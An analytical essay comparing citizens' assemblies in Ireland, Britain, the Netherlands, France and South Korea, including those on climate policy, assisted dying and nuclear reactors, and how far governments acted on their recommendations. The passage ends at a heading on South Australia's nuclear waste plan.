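The October 2018 budget weakens the claim that the assembly brought about the tax increase. Ministers had the members' report and their own experts' advice, and had talked of an increase, but decided against it. Over the following year, a special parliamentary committee took up the report. Both houses had created the committee to consider the assembly's climate recommendations, much as they had done for abortion. The committee's report, *Climate Change: A Cross-Party Consensus for Action* (2019), supported the rise to €80. Sinn Féin and People Before Profit opposed the tax, but the two largest parties of the time had both publicly committed to the increase, so neither could easily campaign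 against it if the other introduced it.

The experts chose the €80 figure, since the assembly had not named a rate. Pressure also came from outside the assembly. Schoolchildren went on strike over the climate in March 2019, the Greens did well in local and European elections that May, and they joined the government after the 2020 election. The Greens wanted a higher carbon tax regardless of the assembly, and they are the most likely reason for the move from €80 to €100.

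The assembly's clearest contribution was to prompt parliament to set up a committee to work through its recommendations. The government also partly followed its conditions on spending. The 2020 coalition promised to spend the additional carbon tax revenue, an expected €9.5 billion over ten years, on home insulation, welfare payments and help for farmers. Members had asked for poorer households to be exempt from the tax increases. Ministers did not exempt them, but they raised the fuel allowance.

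Ireland's 2021 climate act has a similar history. Ninety-seven percent of assembly members wanted an independent body with new legal powers to keep climate change at the center of policy. The committee turned this into a proposal for a law with a 2050 target and five-year emissions limits called carbon budgets. The act includes both, along with a 51 percent cut in emissions between 2018 and 2030, and it makes the Advisory Council responsible for proposing the budgets. Britain had passed a similar law in 2008, so Irish politicians did not need an assembly to give them the idea, but they had not adopted carbon budgets in the following nine years.

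The most important recommendation the government left out was to tax emissions from farming, which produces about a third of Ireland's total, and to reward farmers for storing carbon in their land. Eighty-nine percent of members voted for it, more than supported the carbon tax, yet no government has introduced the farm tax. The large parties' dependence on rural votes probably explains the difference better than anything that happened in the assembly.

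It is harder to tell whether the assembly made the carbon tax more acceptable to the wider public. Ireland's increase of €6 a tonne in October 2019 did not set off protests like those in France, but it added only about 2 cents to a litre of diesel. The increase that France suspended would have added 6.5 cents. People may tolerate a small rise without having been persuaded to support it.

### Climate Assembly UK

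Britain's assembly had no comparable path into government. Six committees of the House of Commons commissioned it in 2019, soon after Parliament set a target of net zero emissions by 2050, meaning that the country would remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as it emits. These committees question ministers and publish reports but don't make policy. The government had not asked for an assembly or made any commitments to it. Two charitable foundations paid most of the cost.

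The 108 members of Climate Assembly UK met over six weekends between January and May 2020, the last three online. They considered how the country should reach net zero, a question that covers nearly everything people eat, buy, drive and heat. Because the subject was so broad, the organizers divided members into three groups, for travel, the home, and consumption and land use, so roughly 35 people voted on most subjects. *The Path to Net Zero* (2020), the assembly's report, gives 80 percent support, or about 28 people, for a tax that rises as people fly more often and further. *The scope of climate assemblies* (2021), by Stephen Elstub and colleagues, who evaluated the process, argues that the assembly covered so much that it lost depth.

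All the members considered electricity, and 95 percent supported offshore wind, 78 percent onshore wind and 34 percent nuclear power. The travel group wanted to end sales of new petrol, diesel and hybrid cars between 2030 and 2035. The group on food wanted people to eat 20 to 40 percent less meat and dairy, by choice rather than by law.

No rule required ministers to answer the assembly. The Commons business committee held a follow-up inquiry and, in *Climate Assembly UK: where are we now?* (2021), pressed ministers to take the recommendations seriously. The government replies to committee reports by convention, so the assembly got its official answer only indirectly, more than a year after it had finished.

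Government policy matched the members' views mainly where ministers already agreed with them. In November 2020 the government announced that sales of new petrol and diesel cars would end in 2030, but the prime minister had been bringing the date forward since February, when the assembly was halfway through. Ministers supported offshore wind, as they had for years. They kept planning rules that almost blocked onshore wind in England, and a new government removed these in 2024. They backed new nuclear power stations despite the members' doubts. On flying, the *Jet Zero Strategy* (2022) relied on cleaner fuels and aircraft, and ministers did not tax frequent flyers more.

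The assembly had more influence on the government's official adviser, the Climate Change Committee. Assembly members had accepted 25 to 50 percent growth in air passengers by 2050, depending on how fast the technology improved, and the committee's main plan, published that December, assumed 25 percent. Parliament then adopted the plan's overall emissions limit, but ministers did not adopt the assumption about flying that helped make it achievable.

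British ministers had no wish to restrict flying, so they had no use for the cover that the members' votes offered.

### What members ask for and what governments plan

Other countries' assemblies have also wanted people to fly and drive less. *Citizens call for sufficiency and regulation* (Jonas Lage and colleagues, 2023) compared 860 recommendations from assemblies in ten European countries and one at EU level with the climate plans that governments submit to the European Union. "Sufficiency" measures, which cut emissions by reducing consumption rather than by making the same goods more cleanly, appeared in 39 percent of the assemblies' recommendations, a share three to six times higher than in the governments' plans. Assembly members also relied much more on regulation than governments did, and sufficiency measures received 93 percent approval on average.

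Lage and colleagues conclude that sufficiency is missing from government policy because politicians are reluctant and other interests compete with it, not because such policies lack legitimacy. The gap is too large to dismiss, but the comparison somewhat favors the assemblies. Government plans must cover power stations and heavy industry, where consuming less is seldom the obvious answer, while assemblies often get questions about food, travel and homes. The study also counts measures without weighting them, so a car-free Sunday counts as much as a limit on airport growth. The 93 percent figure reflects the views of people who had spent weeks on the subject. The French public opposed the lower motorway speed limit, a measure of the kind the study counted.

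Britain's Centre for Climate Change and Social Transformations (CAST) reviewed 25 academic publications on national climate assemblies. Its *Using citizens' assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025) concludes that few assemblies have had a clear effect on policy. One reason it gives is that policymaking often has no stage at which officials could incorporate an assembly's proposals. Another is that the body commissioning an assembly chooses the question and format and then decides how to respond. Politicians also tend to see assemblies as a challenge to their authority, although CAST cites studies in which politicians who took part thought better of them afterwards.

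### The Dutch assembly of 2025

The Netherlands tried to solve the problem of uptake before its assembly met. The government committed itself to a reasoned reply to every recommendation, and parliament committed itself to a debate. The assembly considered how the Dutch could eat, use goods and travel in ways that are better for the climate, a narrower question than Britain's. The 175 participants worked over seven weekends and delivered their advice on December 1, 2025, when a caretaker cabinet was in office. The next cabinet replied on May 29, 2026, just within the six-month limit.

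The Dutch climate assembly adopted a recommendation only if more than 75 percent of members voted for it. Thirteen of the 23 recommendations passed, and the other ten failed with between 56 and 74 percent. Under this rule, the Irish carbon tax would have passed narrowly and the French motorway limit would have failed. *Impact Assessment of the National Citizens' Assembly on Climate Advice*, by the independent research institute CE Delft, covers all 23 recommendations. It estimated the possible cut in greenhouse gas emissions at 4 to 12 percent, according to DutchNews' *Climate panel calls for action on food waste and train tickets* (2025).

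The 13 adopted recommendations contain 82 separate proposals. The Dutch government's *Nationaal Burgerberaad Klimaat* (2026) gives a decision on each.

| Theme | Accepted | To decide later | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Goods | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Travel | 19 | 6 | 10 |
| General, such as a lobbying register | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 41 (50%) | 18 (22%) | 23 (28%) |

Half is a good result compared with the French figures, but much of what the government accepted was already its policy. At the ministry's request, Tom and Mesdaghi (2026) of the institute TNO examined the fairness of the response in *Quick scan Rechtvaardigheidsaspecten van de aangenomen aanbevelingen van het Nationaal Burgerberaad Klimaat*. They found that for most of the 13 recommendations, the accepted measures largely matched existing or planned policy. For example, members asked for working groups on recycling,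 and the government accepted this by keeping its existing group. The sustainability label for products follows European law.

Many of the accepted measures, such as clearer icons on food packaging, inform people without costing them much. The government did not accept most of the charges on pollution that members wanted. It refused to create a market in emission permits for farms and postponed its decision on a plastics tax. It aims for organic farming to reach 15 percent by 2030, while members wanted 25 percent. It refused some measures on legal grounds, such as a levy on manufacturers outside Europe, which would break trade rules. In other cases, it lacked the authority or preferred to wait for European action. Tom and Mesdaghi think European action could prevent companies from moving their emissions abroad but would take longer.

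The Dutch cabinet rejected the kind of condition that Irish members had put on their carbon tax. The Dutch assembly wanted to tie certain taxes to certain uses, for instance by returning the proceeds of a product levy directly to consumers. Dutch budget rules keep income and spending apart, so the cabinet offered at most to adopt a tax and a subsidy side by side. Finance ministries have sensible reasons for such rules, but taxpayers who distrust the government have less reason to believe in a subsidy that isn't tied to the tax.

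The government also has to report on its progress every September for two years. *'Your voice has been heard'*, by the German direct-democracy campaign group Mehr Demokratie, adds that the assembly stays in place for a year after its final meeting to monitor what ministers and parliament do. Researchers who evaluated the process found that cooperation with the cabinet and parliament had worked well, although members felt that politicians had otherwise been little involved. The cabinet sent the full reports to parliament on November 9, together with the Dutch government's *Onafhankelijke evaluatie Nationaal Burgerberaad Klimaat* (2026).

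Three days later, members of parliament proposed opposing motions. Van Oosterhout (2026), in *Motie van het lid Van Oosterhout over inzicht*, asked for two years of progress reports on each of the 82 proposals, with dates and funding where relevant. A second motion by the same member, *Motie van het lid Van Oosterhout over bij de voorjaarsbesluitvorming de deelaanbevelingen* (2026), asked for the postponed proposals to be included in the spring budget decisions. Kops (2026), in *Motie van het lid Kops over de adviezen naar de prullenbak verwijzen*, asked the government to throw the advice away and never hold another climate assembly. Kops argued that asking what is "better for the climate" had made it certain in advance that the answer would be more climate policy.

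Kops has a point that also applies to the French and British assemblies, which had to say how to reach a goal that others had set. Members could choose gentle measures over harsh ones, and the Dutch panel included climate sceptics, but nobody asked members whether the goal was worth the cost. That division of work is reasonable for people who accept the goal. But such an assembly has little to offer people who reject it, who are often the ones whose consent a government lacks.

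### Which features go with uptake

The table lists four features alongside the outcomes. It includes Scotland, where a 2019 law required ministers to convene a climate assembly and respond to it within six months.

| Assembly | Who commissioned it | Question | Duty to reply | Follow-up | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, 2017 | Parliament | Broad | Yes | Special parliamentary committee | Carbon tax and climate act, no farm tax |
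| France, 2019–20 | President and prime minister | Broad | President's promise | Members graded the response | 20% in full and 51% in part by 2025 |
| UK, 2020 | Six parliamentary committees | Broad | None | Inquiry by one committee | Little that ministers had not already planned |
| Scotland, 2020–21 | Ministers, as the law required | Broad | Yes, by law | Government response | Reply to all 81 recommendations, but 2030 climate target dropped in 2024 |
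| Netherlands, 2025 | Government, with parliament | Narrower | Yes | Debate, yearly reports, monitoring by members | Half accepted, much of it existing policy |

Backing from the people in power seems necessary, but it wasn't sufficient in France. Macron had far more power over policy than any Irish committee, and he used it to weaken the proposals. Ireland's advantage may have been that its committee included the opposition. A carbon tax that rises every year until 2030 has to survive several elections, so it needs the support of parties that might form the next government.

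Practitioners usually advise a narrow question. De Haagse Hogeschool's *Impact van de burgerberaden in Laakkwartier-Spoorwijk en Statenkwartier* (2025), a study of two neighborhood assemblies in The Hague, recommends one because officials can then absorb the advice more easily. Bureau Burgerberaad's *Sleutelfactoren voor succesvolle opvolging* (2024), which a Dutch non-profit wrote for the national assembly, also advises limiting the number of recommendations and ranking them. The advice about recommendations fits the national cases better. Ireland's question was very broad, but its members made only 13 recommendations, compared with 149 in France, and a committee can debate 13 one by one.

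There is less agreement about how detailed the proposals should be. Goda Perlaviciute and two colleagues argue that drafting laws, as the French members had to, requires technical knowledge that most citizens lack. According to EP Groningen's *Values rise to the top in Dutch national climate citizens assembly*, they would rather have assemblies tell politicians what people value and worry about. But Averchenkova and colleagues found that the French government was more responsive to detailed proposals. A government can easily welcome a statement of values and then ignore it, as Irish voters saw when theirs rewrote the amendment on care. The Irish climate assembly took a middle course by agreeing on a tax and its conditions and leaving the rate to others.

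Governments reliably reply to an assembly's recommendations when they have a duty to do so. The reply gives members and opponents reasons they can argue with, which may help with losers' consent, but the Scottish and Dutch cases suggest that the duty does much less to change policy. A follow-up body probably matters more if it has power. Irish committee members could commit their parties to a tax, while the French members could only give the government's response low grades.

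These are guesses from very few cases. Four features that an assembly either has or lacks can combine in 16 ways, and Europe has held only around a dozen national climate assemblies. CAST warns that each is so particular to its setting that its effects are hard to predict. There is also no similar country that faced the same choice at the same time without an assembly to serve as a comparison. And governments choose these features. One that already intends to act will more readily promise a reply and set up a committee, so the promise may reflect that intention and have no effect of its own.

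Even the outcomes are poorly measured. *Assessing the effectiveness of climate assemblies* (2025), which proposes a standard method and tests it on two assemblies, finds that researchers have mostly studied how well the meetings ran and have rarely tracked whether recommendations became policy. Counts of those that did usually include measures the government would have taken anyway. The study from The Hague recommends telling members more about existing policy, so that they don't spend time proposing it again. If officials published that information before members voted, anyone could later exclude existing policies when counting the recommendations the government accepted.

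## France: the convention on assisted dying

From December 2022 to April 2023, 184 French people chosen by lottery considered whether the law should allow assisted dying. The term covers assisted suicide, in which a patient takes a lethal drug, and euthanasia, in which someone else administers it. About three-quarters of those who voted were in favor. Parliament passed a law in July 2026, after its upper house had rejected the bill three times.

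A 2016 law let doctors keep a patient sedated until death only if the patient was suffering greatly and likely to die soon. Some patients traveled to Belgium or Switzerland for assisted dying instead. President Macron promised to open a debate on the issue when he ran for re-election in 2022, and on September 13 of that year he announced a citizens' convention. The same day, the national ethics committee advised that assisted dying could be ethical, but that changing the law would be wrong without also improving palliative care, which relieves the suffering of seriously ill patients.

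As with abortion in Ireland, the main question was moral, and most of the public had already taken a side. *Learnings from the French Citizens' Convention on the End of Life* (Ehsassi and Landemore, 2023) reports polls from 2019 and 2021 showing more than 80 percent support for some form of assisted dying. Many palliative-care doctors and the main religious bodies objected. If anything, the public was more supportive than many of the specialists, unlike on the carbon tax, where experts favored a policy the public was reluctant to accept.

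### How members worked and voted

Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne asked members whether the existing end-of-life arrangements suited the different situations people faced or needed changes. Recruiters called random phone numbers and filled the same six quotas as for the climate convention. Some organizers also wanted quotas for religion and attitudes, but the committee in charge decided against them because asking about religion is sensitive in France.

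This created the same risk as in Ireland, where opponents of abortion seem to have stayed away. There is little sign that opponents of assisted dying did so in France, since the share of members who voted against it was at least as large as polls would suggest. But those votes came after months of discussion, so they don't show what members thought when they arrived.

Members met for 27 days over nine weekends and heard more than 60 people. These included Catholic, Muslim, Jewish, Protestant and Orthodox leaders, and specialists from countries that allow assisted dying. Claire Fourcade of the French palliative-care society debated Jonathan Denis of ADMD, an association that campaigns for assisted dying.

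Ninety-seven percent of members wanted better care at the end of life, according to the final report published by CESE, the advisory council that hosted both French conventions. Members adopted 65 proposals for improving it, each by more than 66 percent. Twenty-one French departments had no palliative-care unit. On assisted dying, 75.6 percent voted in favor and 23.2 percent against, according to CESE's *Synthèse de la Convention citoyenne sur la fin de vie* (2023). Members then chose the form of assisted dying they thought most suitable.

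| Preferred form | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| None, because opposed to assisted dying | 18% |
| Assisted suicide only | 10% |
| Assisted suicide, with euthanasia as an exception | 28% |
| Either one, as the patient chooses | 40% |
| Euthanasia only | 3% |
| Abstained | 1% |

The first row is lower than 23 percent, presumably because some opponents preferred to help choose the form. Letting the patient choose was the most popular option, but the first three rows received 56 percent of the votes, so more than half of the members wanted euthanasia to be at most an exception. Members also voted 71 percent to 15 percent to put conditions on access, but could not agree about minors.

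Most members arrived with an opinion. In *Deux Conventions citoyennes* (Thoury and Pech, 2023), Claire Thoury, who chaired the governance committee, said that many changed their minds, though more often about practical conditions than about the principle of assisted dying.

### Making room for the minority

Some opponents of assisted dying complained in the early sessions that nobody was listening to them. From the fifth session, organizers let members work in groups with others who shared their opinion. Ehsassi and Landemore report that this did not split the convention, and that opponents became more confident and more influential. In a survey of members by Crédoc, a research institute, 57 percent said these groups had encouraged discussion.

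The final report sets out the minority's case in five arguments:

- Few people knew about the 2016 law and hospitals did not fully apply it, so the country should try that first.
- Relatives or circumstances might put pressure on vulnerable people.
- Assisted dying could drive staff out of a strained health system and weaken patients' trust in doctors.
- It would undermine a society's duty to care for its members.
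- Any conditions would loosen over time, because people they excluded would call them discriminatory.

Ninety-two percent of members approved the report, which was possible because approving it did not mean supporting assisted dying. Like Oregon's one-page statement, the report also shows readers who share the minority's values why its members were not persuaded, which partly answers Cristina Lafont's objection to assemblies.

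Ehsassi and Landemore also found faults. The supposedly small groups had 10 to 30 people, a few facilitators did too little, and organizers held too many votes too early. Both researchers had official roles in the convention, so their criticisms are more convincing than their praise.

### What organizers changed after the climate convention

Macron did not repeat the promise he had made to the climate convention, to pass its proposals on "without filter". Yaël Braun-Pivet, president of the National Assembly (the lower house), came to the first session to explain parliament's role. Thoury says the visit cleared up the mistaken belief, dating from the climate convention, that "without filter" meant every proposal would be adopted.

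Ehsassi and Landemore describe a tenser exchange. When members kept asking what the government would do with their proposals, Braun-Pivet told them that they did not represent the French people and had no legitimacy to make decisions. CESE's president, Thierry Beaudet, replied that the members were more diverse than any elected body. Members at least started work without a promise that nobody could keep.

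The convention's members also had no lawyers to turn their ideas into a bill. Pech regrets this, because drafting forces members to settle the hardest points. He notes that the convention could leave the question of minors open, but politicians could not. Thoury replies that members can give the reasons for a law without writing its articles. Some evidence supports Pech, since the French government had responded better to the climate convention's more detailed proposals.

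Because the question was narrower, all members could work on the same subject. The 75.6 percent vote is therefore better evidence of what members thought than the climate convention's votes on blocks of measures that most of its members had not studied.

The organization was also more settled than it had been for the climate convention. A 2021 law had given CESE the job of running citizens' conventions, and two former members of the climate convention joined the governance committee. Organizers also planned to bring members back so that the minister and the parliamentarian in charge of the bill could explain which proposals they had kept. But the request had again come from the government, and Thoury hoped parliament would commission the next convention.

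### From the report to the law

Macron received the members on April 3, 2023, and promised a bill by the end of that summer, according to the medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. The newspaper also reported that Braun-Pivet now called the members' statements "our compass."

The government did not introduce the bill until April 2024. It covered both palliative care and assisted dying, and it lapsed in June, when Macron dissolved the National Assembly, the lower house, before it had voted on the bill.

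| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | Macron promises a bill by the end of the summer |
| April 2024 | Government introduces a single bill |
| June 2024 | Macron dissolves the National Assembly |
| May 2025 | Deputies approve a new assisted-dying bill for the first time |
| February 2026 | Deputies approve it for the second time |
| June 30, 2026 | Deputies approve it for the third time, by 295 to 232 |
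| July 15, 2026 | Deputies adopt it by 291 to 241, with 29 abstentions |
| August 14, 2026 | Constitutional Council upholds it |
| August 18, 2026 | Macron signs it into law |

When deputies returned to the subject in 2025, they had two bills, one on palliative care and one on assisted dying. This let them support the first and oppose the second, much as the convention's minority had done. But Jean-Noël Jourdan, a convention member who favored assisted dying, told a committee in April 2025 that the convention wanted it to be part of palliative care (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 60*, 2025).

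The Senate, the upper house, rejected the assisted-dying bill three times, and a joint committee failed to agree on a compromise, so the National Assembly made the final decision. *Fin de vie* (Soumillon, 2026) gives the count for the June vote, and *L'Assemblée nationale française adopte définitivement une proposition de loi* (Xinhua, 2026) gives the count for the final vote.

Patients could not use the law immediately. 24matins' *Aide à mourir* (2026) reported in August that the government still had to issue several decrees and was aiming for early 2027.

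### How closely the law followed the convention

According to 24matins, patients must normally take the drug themselves, but a doctor or nurse may administer it if the patient is physically unable to. This is the convention's third option, assisted suicide with euthanasia as an exception. It won only 28 percent of the votes, but it was the compromise between a more permissive rule, which won 40 percent, and a stricter rule or none, which won 28 percent.

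The law limits assisted dying to adults with a serious, incurable illness in an advanced phase, whose suffering resists treatment or is unbearable to them, and who can express a free and informed wish. A doctor decides after consulting other professionals, and the patient then has at least two days to reflect. Health workers can refuse to take part. The convention had also wanted medical eligibility criteria, a collective assessment and a right for staff to refuse. But these are obvious safeguards that lawmakers could have taken from foreign laws, so the resemblance doesn't prove that the convention influenced the law.

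Some later changes addressed the minority's fears. In February 2026 deputies approved an offence of obstructing access to assisted dying and added an offence of inciting people to use it, according to franceinfo's *Les députés valident le délit d'entrave au droit à l'aide à mourir* (2026). The Constitutional Council then approved the law with three reservations. Kathpress' *Frankreichs Verfassungsrat billigt Sterbehilfe mit Vorbehalten* reports that one requires doctors to seek and consider the opinion of a patient's legal guardian, if there is one. The other two concern the right to refuse, which the Council wanted to extend to pharmacists.

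### How opponents judged the convention

At the 2025 hearing, Marine Hamelet, a deputy from the far-right National Rally, said the convention lacked credibility because Beaudet was a committed supporter of euthanasia and had made his career in health insurance mutuals. She also objected to the cost of €4.3 million, or €863 per member per day, although the climate convention had cost more.

Thoury answered that Beaudet had given up chairing the governance committee because he had taken a public position, and that he had stayed out of the members' debates. She added that most of the health workers who addressed the convention had opposed assisted dying. If she is right, critics can't easily argue that organizers chose friendly witnesses to get the result they wanted. But Hamelet's complaint was partly about appearances, and opponents have an easy reason to distrust the result when the host's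 president has campaigned for one side.

Soline Castel, a member who had voted against assisted dying, gave better evidence of the convention's fairness. She told the committee that opponents had received at least half of the speaking time and that the convention had helped her develop her arguments. She then used those arguments against the bill, which she thought more permissive than the 2024 version. She objected to letting nurses administer the drug and to checking cases only after the patient had died.

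Castel accepted the procedure but not the policy, and the convention had never asked her to accept the policy. This is a limited kind of losers' consent, and one member's example can't show how common it was, even among the minority. Opponents outside the convention continued their opposition to the end. Before the Constitutional Council ruled, some publicly demanded that several Council members withdraw from the case, and there were two formal requests to exclude members, according to Benzina (2026), in *La légitimité du Conseil constitutionnel à l'épreuve de l'aide à mourir (1/2)*.

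### Cover and delay

Supporters in parliament found the convention useful. Olivier Falorni, the deputy who led work on the assisted-dying bill, had been rather against holding it but later called it indispensable, according to Thoury. At the hearing he asked members how the bill compared with the model they had proposed. When the Constitutional Council upheld the law, Macron said the ruling completed an "exemplary" democratic debate, according to RTL's *Une forme d'assistance au suicide sous conditions* (2026).

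The politicians who used the convention needed it to answer doctors and religious leaders, not to protect themselves from voters, who mostly agreed with them. A vote by ordinary people who had listened to both groups for months was a better answer than a poll. But the convention persuaded far fewer politicians than the Irish assembly had. Only 52 percent of the deputies who took part in the final vote, including those who abstained, supported the law, and the Senate never accepted it. In Ireland, the lower house had passed the abortion referendum bill by more than three to one.

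There is little evidence that the convention changed public opinion. Support was already above 80 percent, so there were few people left to persuade. Ehsassi and Landemore say the convention's connection with the public was weak. Organizers had decided against an online platform for outside suggestions because it would have been hard to manage. France, unlike Ireland, did not hold a referendum.

The convention slowed the decision only slightly. It reported less than seven months after Macron announced it, in a process that took 47 months. The government then spent a year preparing its bill. If ministers had kept their promise of a bill by the end of summer 2023, deputies would have had about nine months to consider it before the dissolution. Macron might have introduced a bill as soon as the ethics committee reported in 2022, but he had promised a debate first, and he was evidently in no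 hurry, since he let a year pass after the convention's report.

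## Nuclear power and waste: South Korea and South Australia

The South Korean and South Australian cases come closest to a dispute over a technical risk, because governments there put nuclear questions directly to panels chosen by lottery. Abortion and assisted dying are mainly moral questions, and the French climate convention treated nuclear power as settled. In 2016 an Australian jury rejected a plan to store other countries' nuclear waste for money. In 2017 a Korean panel voted to finish two partly built reactors. Each verdict went against the leader whose government had asked for it, though only the Korean one favored the nuclear industry.

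### A president's promise to cancel two reactors

Moon Jae-in became South Korea's president in May 2017 after promising to phase out nuclear power and cancel two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, which a state company was building near Busan. According to Participedia, an online encyclopedia of public participation, the work was 28.8 percent complete and had cost $1.4 billion, and local people expected jobs from it. But the 2011 Fukushima disaster and earthquakes near Korean reactors had frightened many people. *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation* (Kim, Lee and Ngumo, 2019) also mentions a scandal over quality in the nuclear industry.

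In June, Moon's cabinet decided to put the question to a public deliberation. Moon promised to respect whatever it recommended, according to Aju Business Daily. The company suspended work for three months. It expected the suspension to cost about $88 million, World Nuclear News reports in *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*.

*Why deliberative polling?*, an opinion article in the Korea JoongAng Daily, argued that the government should not leave the choice to technical experts, because they would have to apply somebody's values, and in a democracy these should not simply be their own. According to The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017), the government also wanted more informed opinions than a telephone poll could provide.

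An independent committee ran the process as a deliberative poll, so the participants answered surveys and the committee wrote the recommendations. According to its chair, the committee had announced beforehand that it would recommend what the majority wanted if the gap between the two sides was larger than the sampling error (Kim (2017), in *신고리 5·6호기 공론화위원회 위원장 발표문*).

### How the committee chose and briefed the panel

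The committee first surveyed 20,006 adults chosen at random within groups defined by region, sex and age. Interviewers asked them what they thought about the reactors and whether they could attend a three-day forum. From the 5,981 who were willing, the committee drew 500 who matched the full sample on sex, age and opinion about the reactors. Organizers in Ireland and France did not set a quota for opinion on the main question, so critics could claim that one side had stayed away.

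These volunteers seem to have been fairly typical in other ways too, although matching people on one opinion does not guarantee that. According to the Shin-Kori 5 and 6 Public Deliberation Committee's *신고리 5·6호기 공론화 「시민참여형조사」 보고서* (2017), 45.6 percent of the panel wanted the country to use less nuclear power when interviewers first asked, compared with 39.2 percent of the full sample. Most of the gap arose because more of the volunteers had an opinion. Among people who had one, 49 percent of the panel and 47 percent of the full sample wanted less nuclear power.

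Of the 500 members, 478 came to an orientation on September 16 and 471 stayed to the end of the process. They received a 70-page book in which the committee explained the background and each side made its case in a separate chapter. Half of the copies had the two sides' chapters in reverse order. Experts checked the figures in these chapters but not the other arguments. Members could also watch 11 online lectures and send questions to experts from both sides.

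At the forum in October, members spent one session on each side's general case, one on safety and the environment, one on the economics and one on their final judgment. In each session they heard both sides and talked for an hour in groups of nine or ten, and each group then asked each side one question. Many members complained that an hour was too short, especially because they spent much of it choosing their question.

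The committee tested members on eight facts, such as how many reactors the country had. On average, they got 2.8 right before reading the book, 4.8 after studying at home and 6.0 after the forum. They learned a lot, but knowing basic facts like these does not qualify anyone to judge the safety of a reactor design.

### How opinion changed

| Survey of the panel | Finish the reactors | Cancel them | Undecided |
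|---|---|---|---|
| First, before selection | 36.6% | 27.6% | 35.8% |
| Third, after home study | 44.7% | 30.7% | 24.6% |
| Fourth, after the forum | 57.2% | 39.4% | 3.3% |
| Fourth, when members had to choose | 59.5% | 40.5% | – |

Support for finishing the reactors rose by 23 points, but only 5.3 percent of the panel moved from cancelling to finishing, and 2.2 percent moved the other way. The rest of the change came from undecided members, who split 55 to 45 in favor of finishing. Among those with an opinion in the first survey, 57 percent already wanted to finish, so a poll that left out the undecided would have come within three points of the final result.

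The change within age groups was much larger. The next table leaves out people who were undecided in the first survey and compares the others' answers with the final vote.

| Age | Finish, first survey | Finish, final vote |
|---|---|---|
| 19–29 | 38% | 57% |
| 30–39 | 32% | 52% |
| 40–49 | 41% | 45% |
| 50–59 | 69% | 61% |
| 60 and over | 85% | 78% |

Younger members moved toward finishing the reactors while the oldest became less one-sided, and the two shifts nearly cancelled out. The early figures for the youngest group are less reliable because more than half of its members were undecided. Still, the gap between the most and least favorable age groups narrowed from 53 points to 32, a change that is not visible in the national totals.

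Members rated safety as the most important consideration every time, at 6.7 out of 7, and their ratings of other considerations hardly changed. The forum seems to have helped undecided members work out which option suited the values they already held.

Deliberation about nuclear power does not always move people in the same direction. Matsui (2020) compares the Korean poll with one the Japanese government held in 2012, the year after the Fukushima accident. Support for abolishing nuclear power rose significantly in the Japanese poll.

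### A majority for less nuclear power

The committee also asked about the future of nuclear power in general. Moon's government had regarded the phase-out as decided, but the nuclear industry made it part of the argument over the reactors. Kim said the committee could no longer avoid the subject. In the final survey, 53.2 percent of members wanted less nuclear power, 35.5 percent wanted the same amount and 9.7 percent wanted more. Nearly all the increase in support for less nuclear power came during the three-day forum.

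About 19 percent of the panel wanted both to finish the reactors and to use less nuclear power, and neither position would have had a majority without them. They may have had practical reasons for treating the two questions differently. IDE-JETRO's *Approaches to Address Increasing Complexity of Sustainability Challenges in East Asia* (2018) attributes the split in public opinion over the reactors to how much was already built and to the large effect stopping would have on the local economy. Those considerations did not apply to plants not yet under construction.

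The final survey also asked members what the government should do to help the losing side accept the result. If construction resumed, they most wanted stricter safety standards, then more investment in renewable energy and a faster solution for spent fuel. In their own words, 74 members asked for action against corruption in the industry or for more openness, and 59 asked for protection or compensation for nearby residents.

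On October 20 the committee recommended finishing the reactors, reducing the country's use of nuclear power and acting on these requests. Nuclear Engineering International called the first recommendation unexpected. Moon accepted the result two days later and asked supporters of his pledge to accept it too (World Nuclear News, *South Korean president accepts public decision*). On October 24 his cabinet approved resuming construction and a plan for the phase-out (*신고리 5·6호기 건설 재개 방침과 에너지전환(탈원전) 로드맵 확정*, 2017). The reactor operator later set up a group of local residents to observe construction, and Asia Business Daily reports that the group had been running since 2018.

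The second recommendation made it much easier for Moon to comply. He had to break his promise on two reactors but gained public support for the rest of it. Kim and Bae, in *Comparative Analysis of Acceptance Factors for Public Deliberation*, compare the case with a deliberation about a hospital on Jeju, where the authorities overrode the panel. They attribute the difference partly to better deliberation at Shin-Kori and partly to how well the result fitted the government's aims. It is therefore hard to judge a government's promise to follow a panel's recommendations until the panel recommends something the government really does not want.

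### Whether the losers accepted the result

In the final survey, 93.2 percent of members said they would respect the result if it went against them, though only 32.1 percent said they would do so fully. They answered before anyone knew the outcome, so the figures measure what members expected to do, not how the losing side later behaved. Unlike the wider public, members had also spent a month on the process.

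The organized groups on both sides had prepared reasons to reject the result. The coalition against the reactors held a press conference the day before the orientation and threatened to withdraw, according to its opponents' statement, the Korean Nuclear Society's *신고리 5,6호기 건설재개 측 대표단 입장* (2017). The Shin-Kori 5 and 6 pro-construction delegation (2017) then protested that the committee had asked the government to stop state research institutes and the reactor operator from arguing for construction. Four days later, the Korean Nuclear Society (2017) complained that it had disputed 19 items in the other side's chapter of the briefing book, but only two had been corrected and five footnoted.

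After the result, the Korean Nuclear Society (2017) and its allies thanked the members, said they respected the decision and mentioned their complaints only as regrets. They would probably have emphasized those complaints far more if they had lost.

There is little evidence about the actual losers. One disappointed supporter of the phase-out, writing in The Dissolve's *Nuclear twins born out of a wrong question*, still defended public deliberation and blamed the question the government had asked. Supporters of nuclear power lost on the second recommendation, and some did not accept it. A newspaper editorial, *‘신고리 재개’ 결론, 脫원전도 과감히 정리를* (2017), welcomed the vote to finish the reactors but urged the government to drop the phase-out, even though the same 471 people had supported both.

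There is no good measure of what the wider public thought of the verdict. The Hyundai Research Institute's *에너지 전환 정책에 대한 국민 인식 조사* (2017) found that 67.8 percent of 1,014 adults polled nationally wanted less nuclear power, but its interviews were nearly finished when the committee announced its result. Participedia reports that opposition to nuclear power grew after the decision, but the study it cites surveyed students at a single university.

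The committee expected that a policy decided in this way would normally survive a change of government. The decision to finish the reactors survived, but Moon's successor, Yoon Suk-yeol, abandoned the phase-out after taking office in 2022. The panel's support may have had little to do with this difference, because a partly built reactor becomes harder to cancel as construction continues, whereas a new president can easily reverse a long-term plan.

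### South Australia's plan to import nuclear waste

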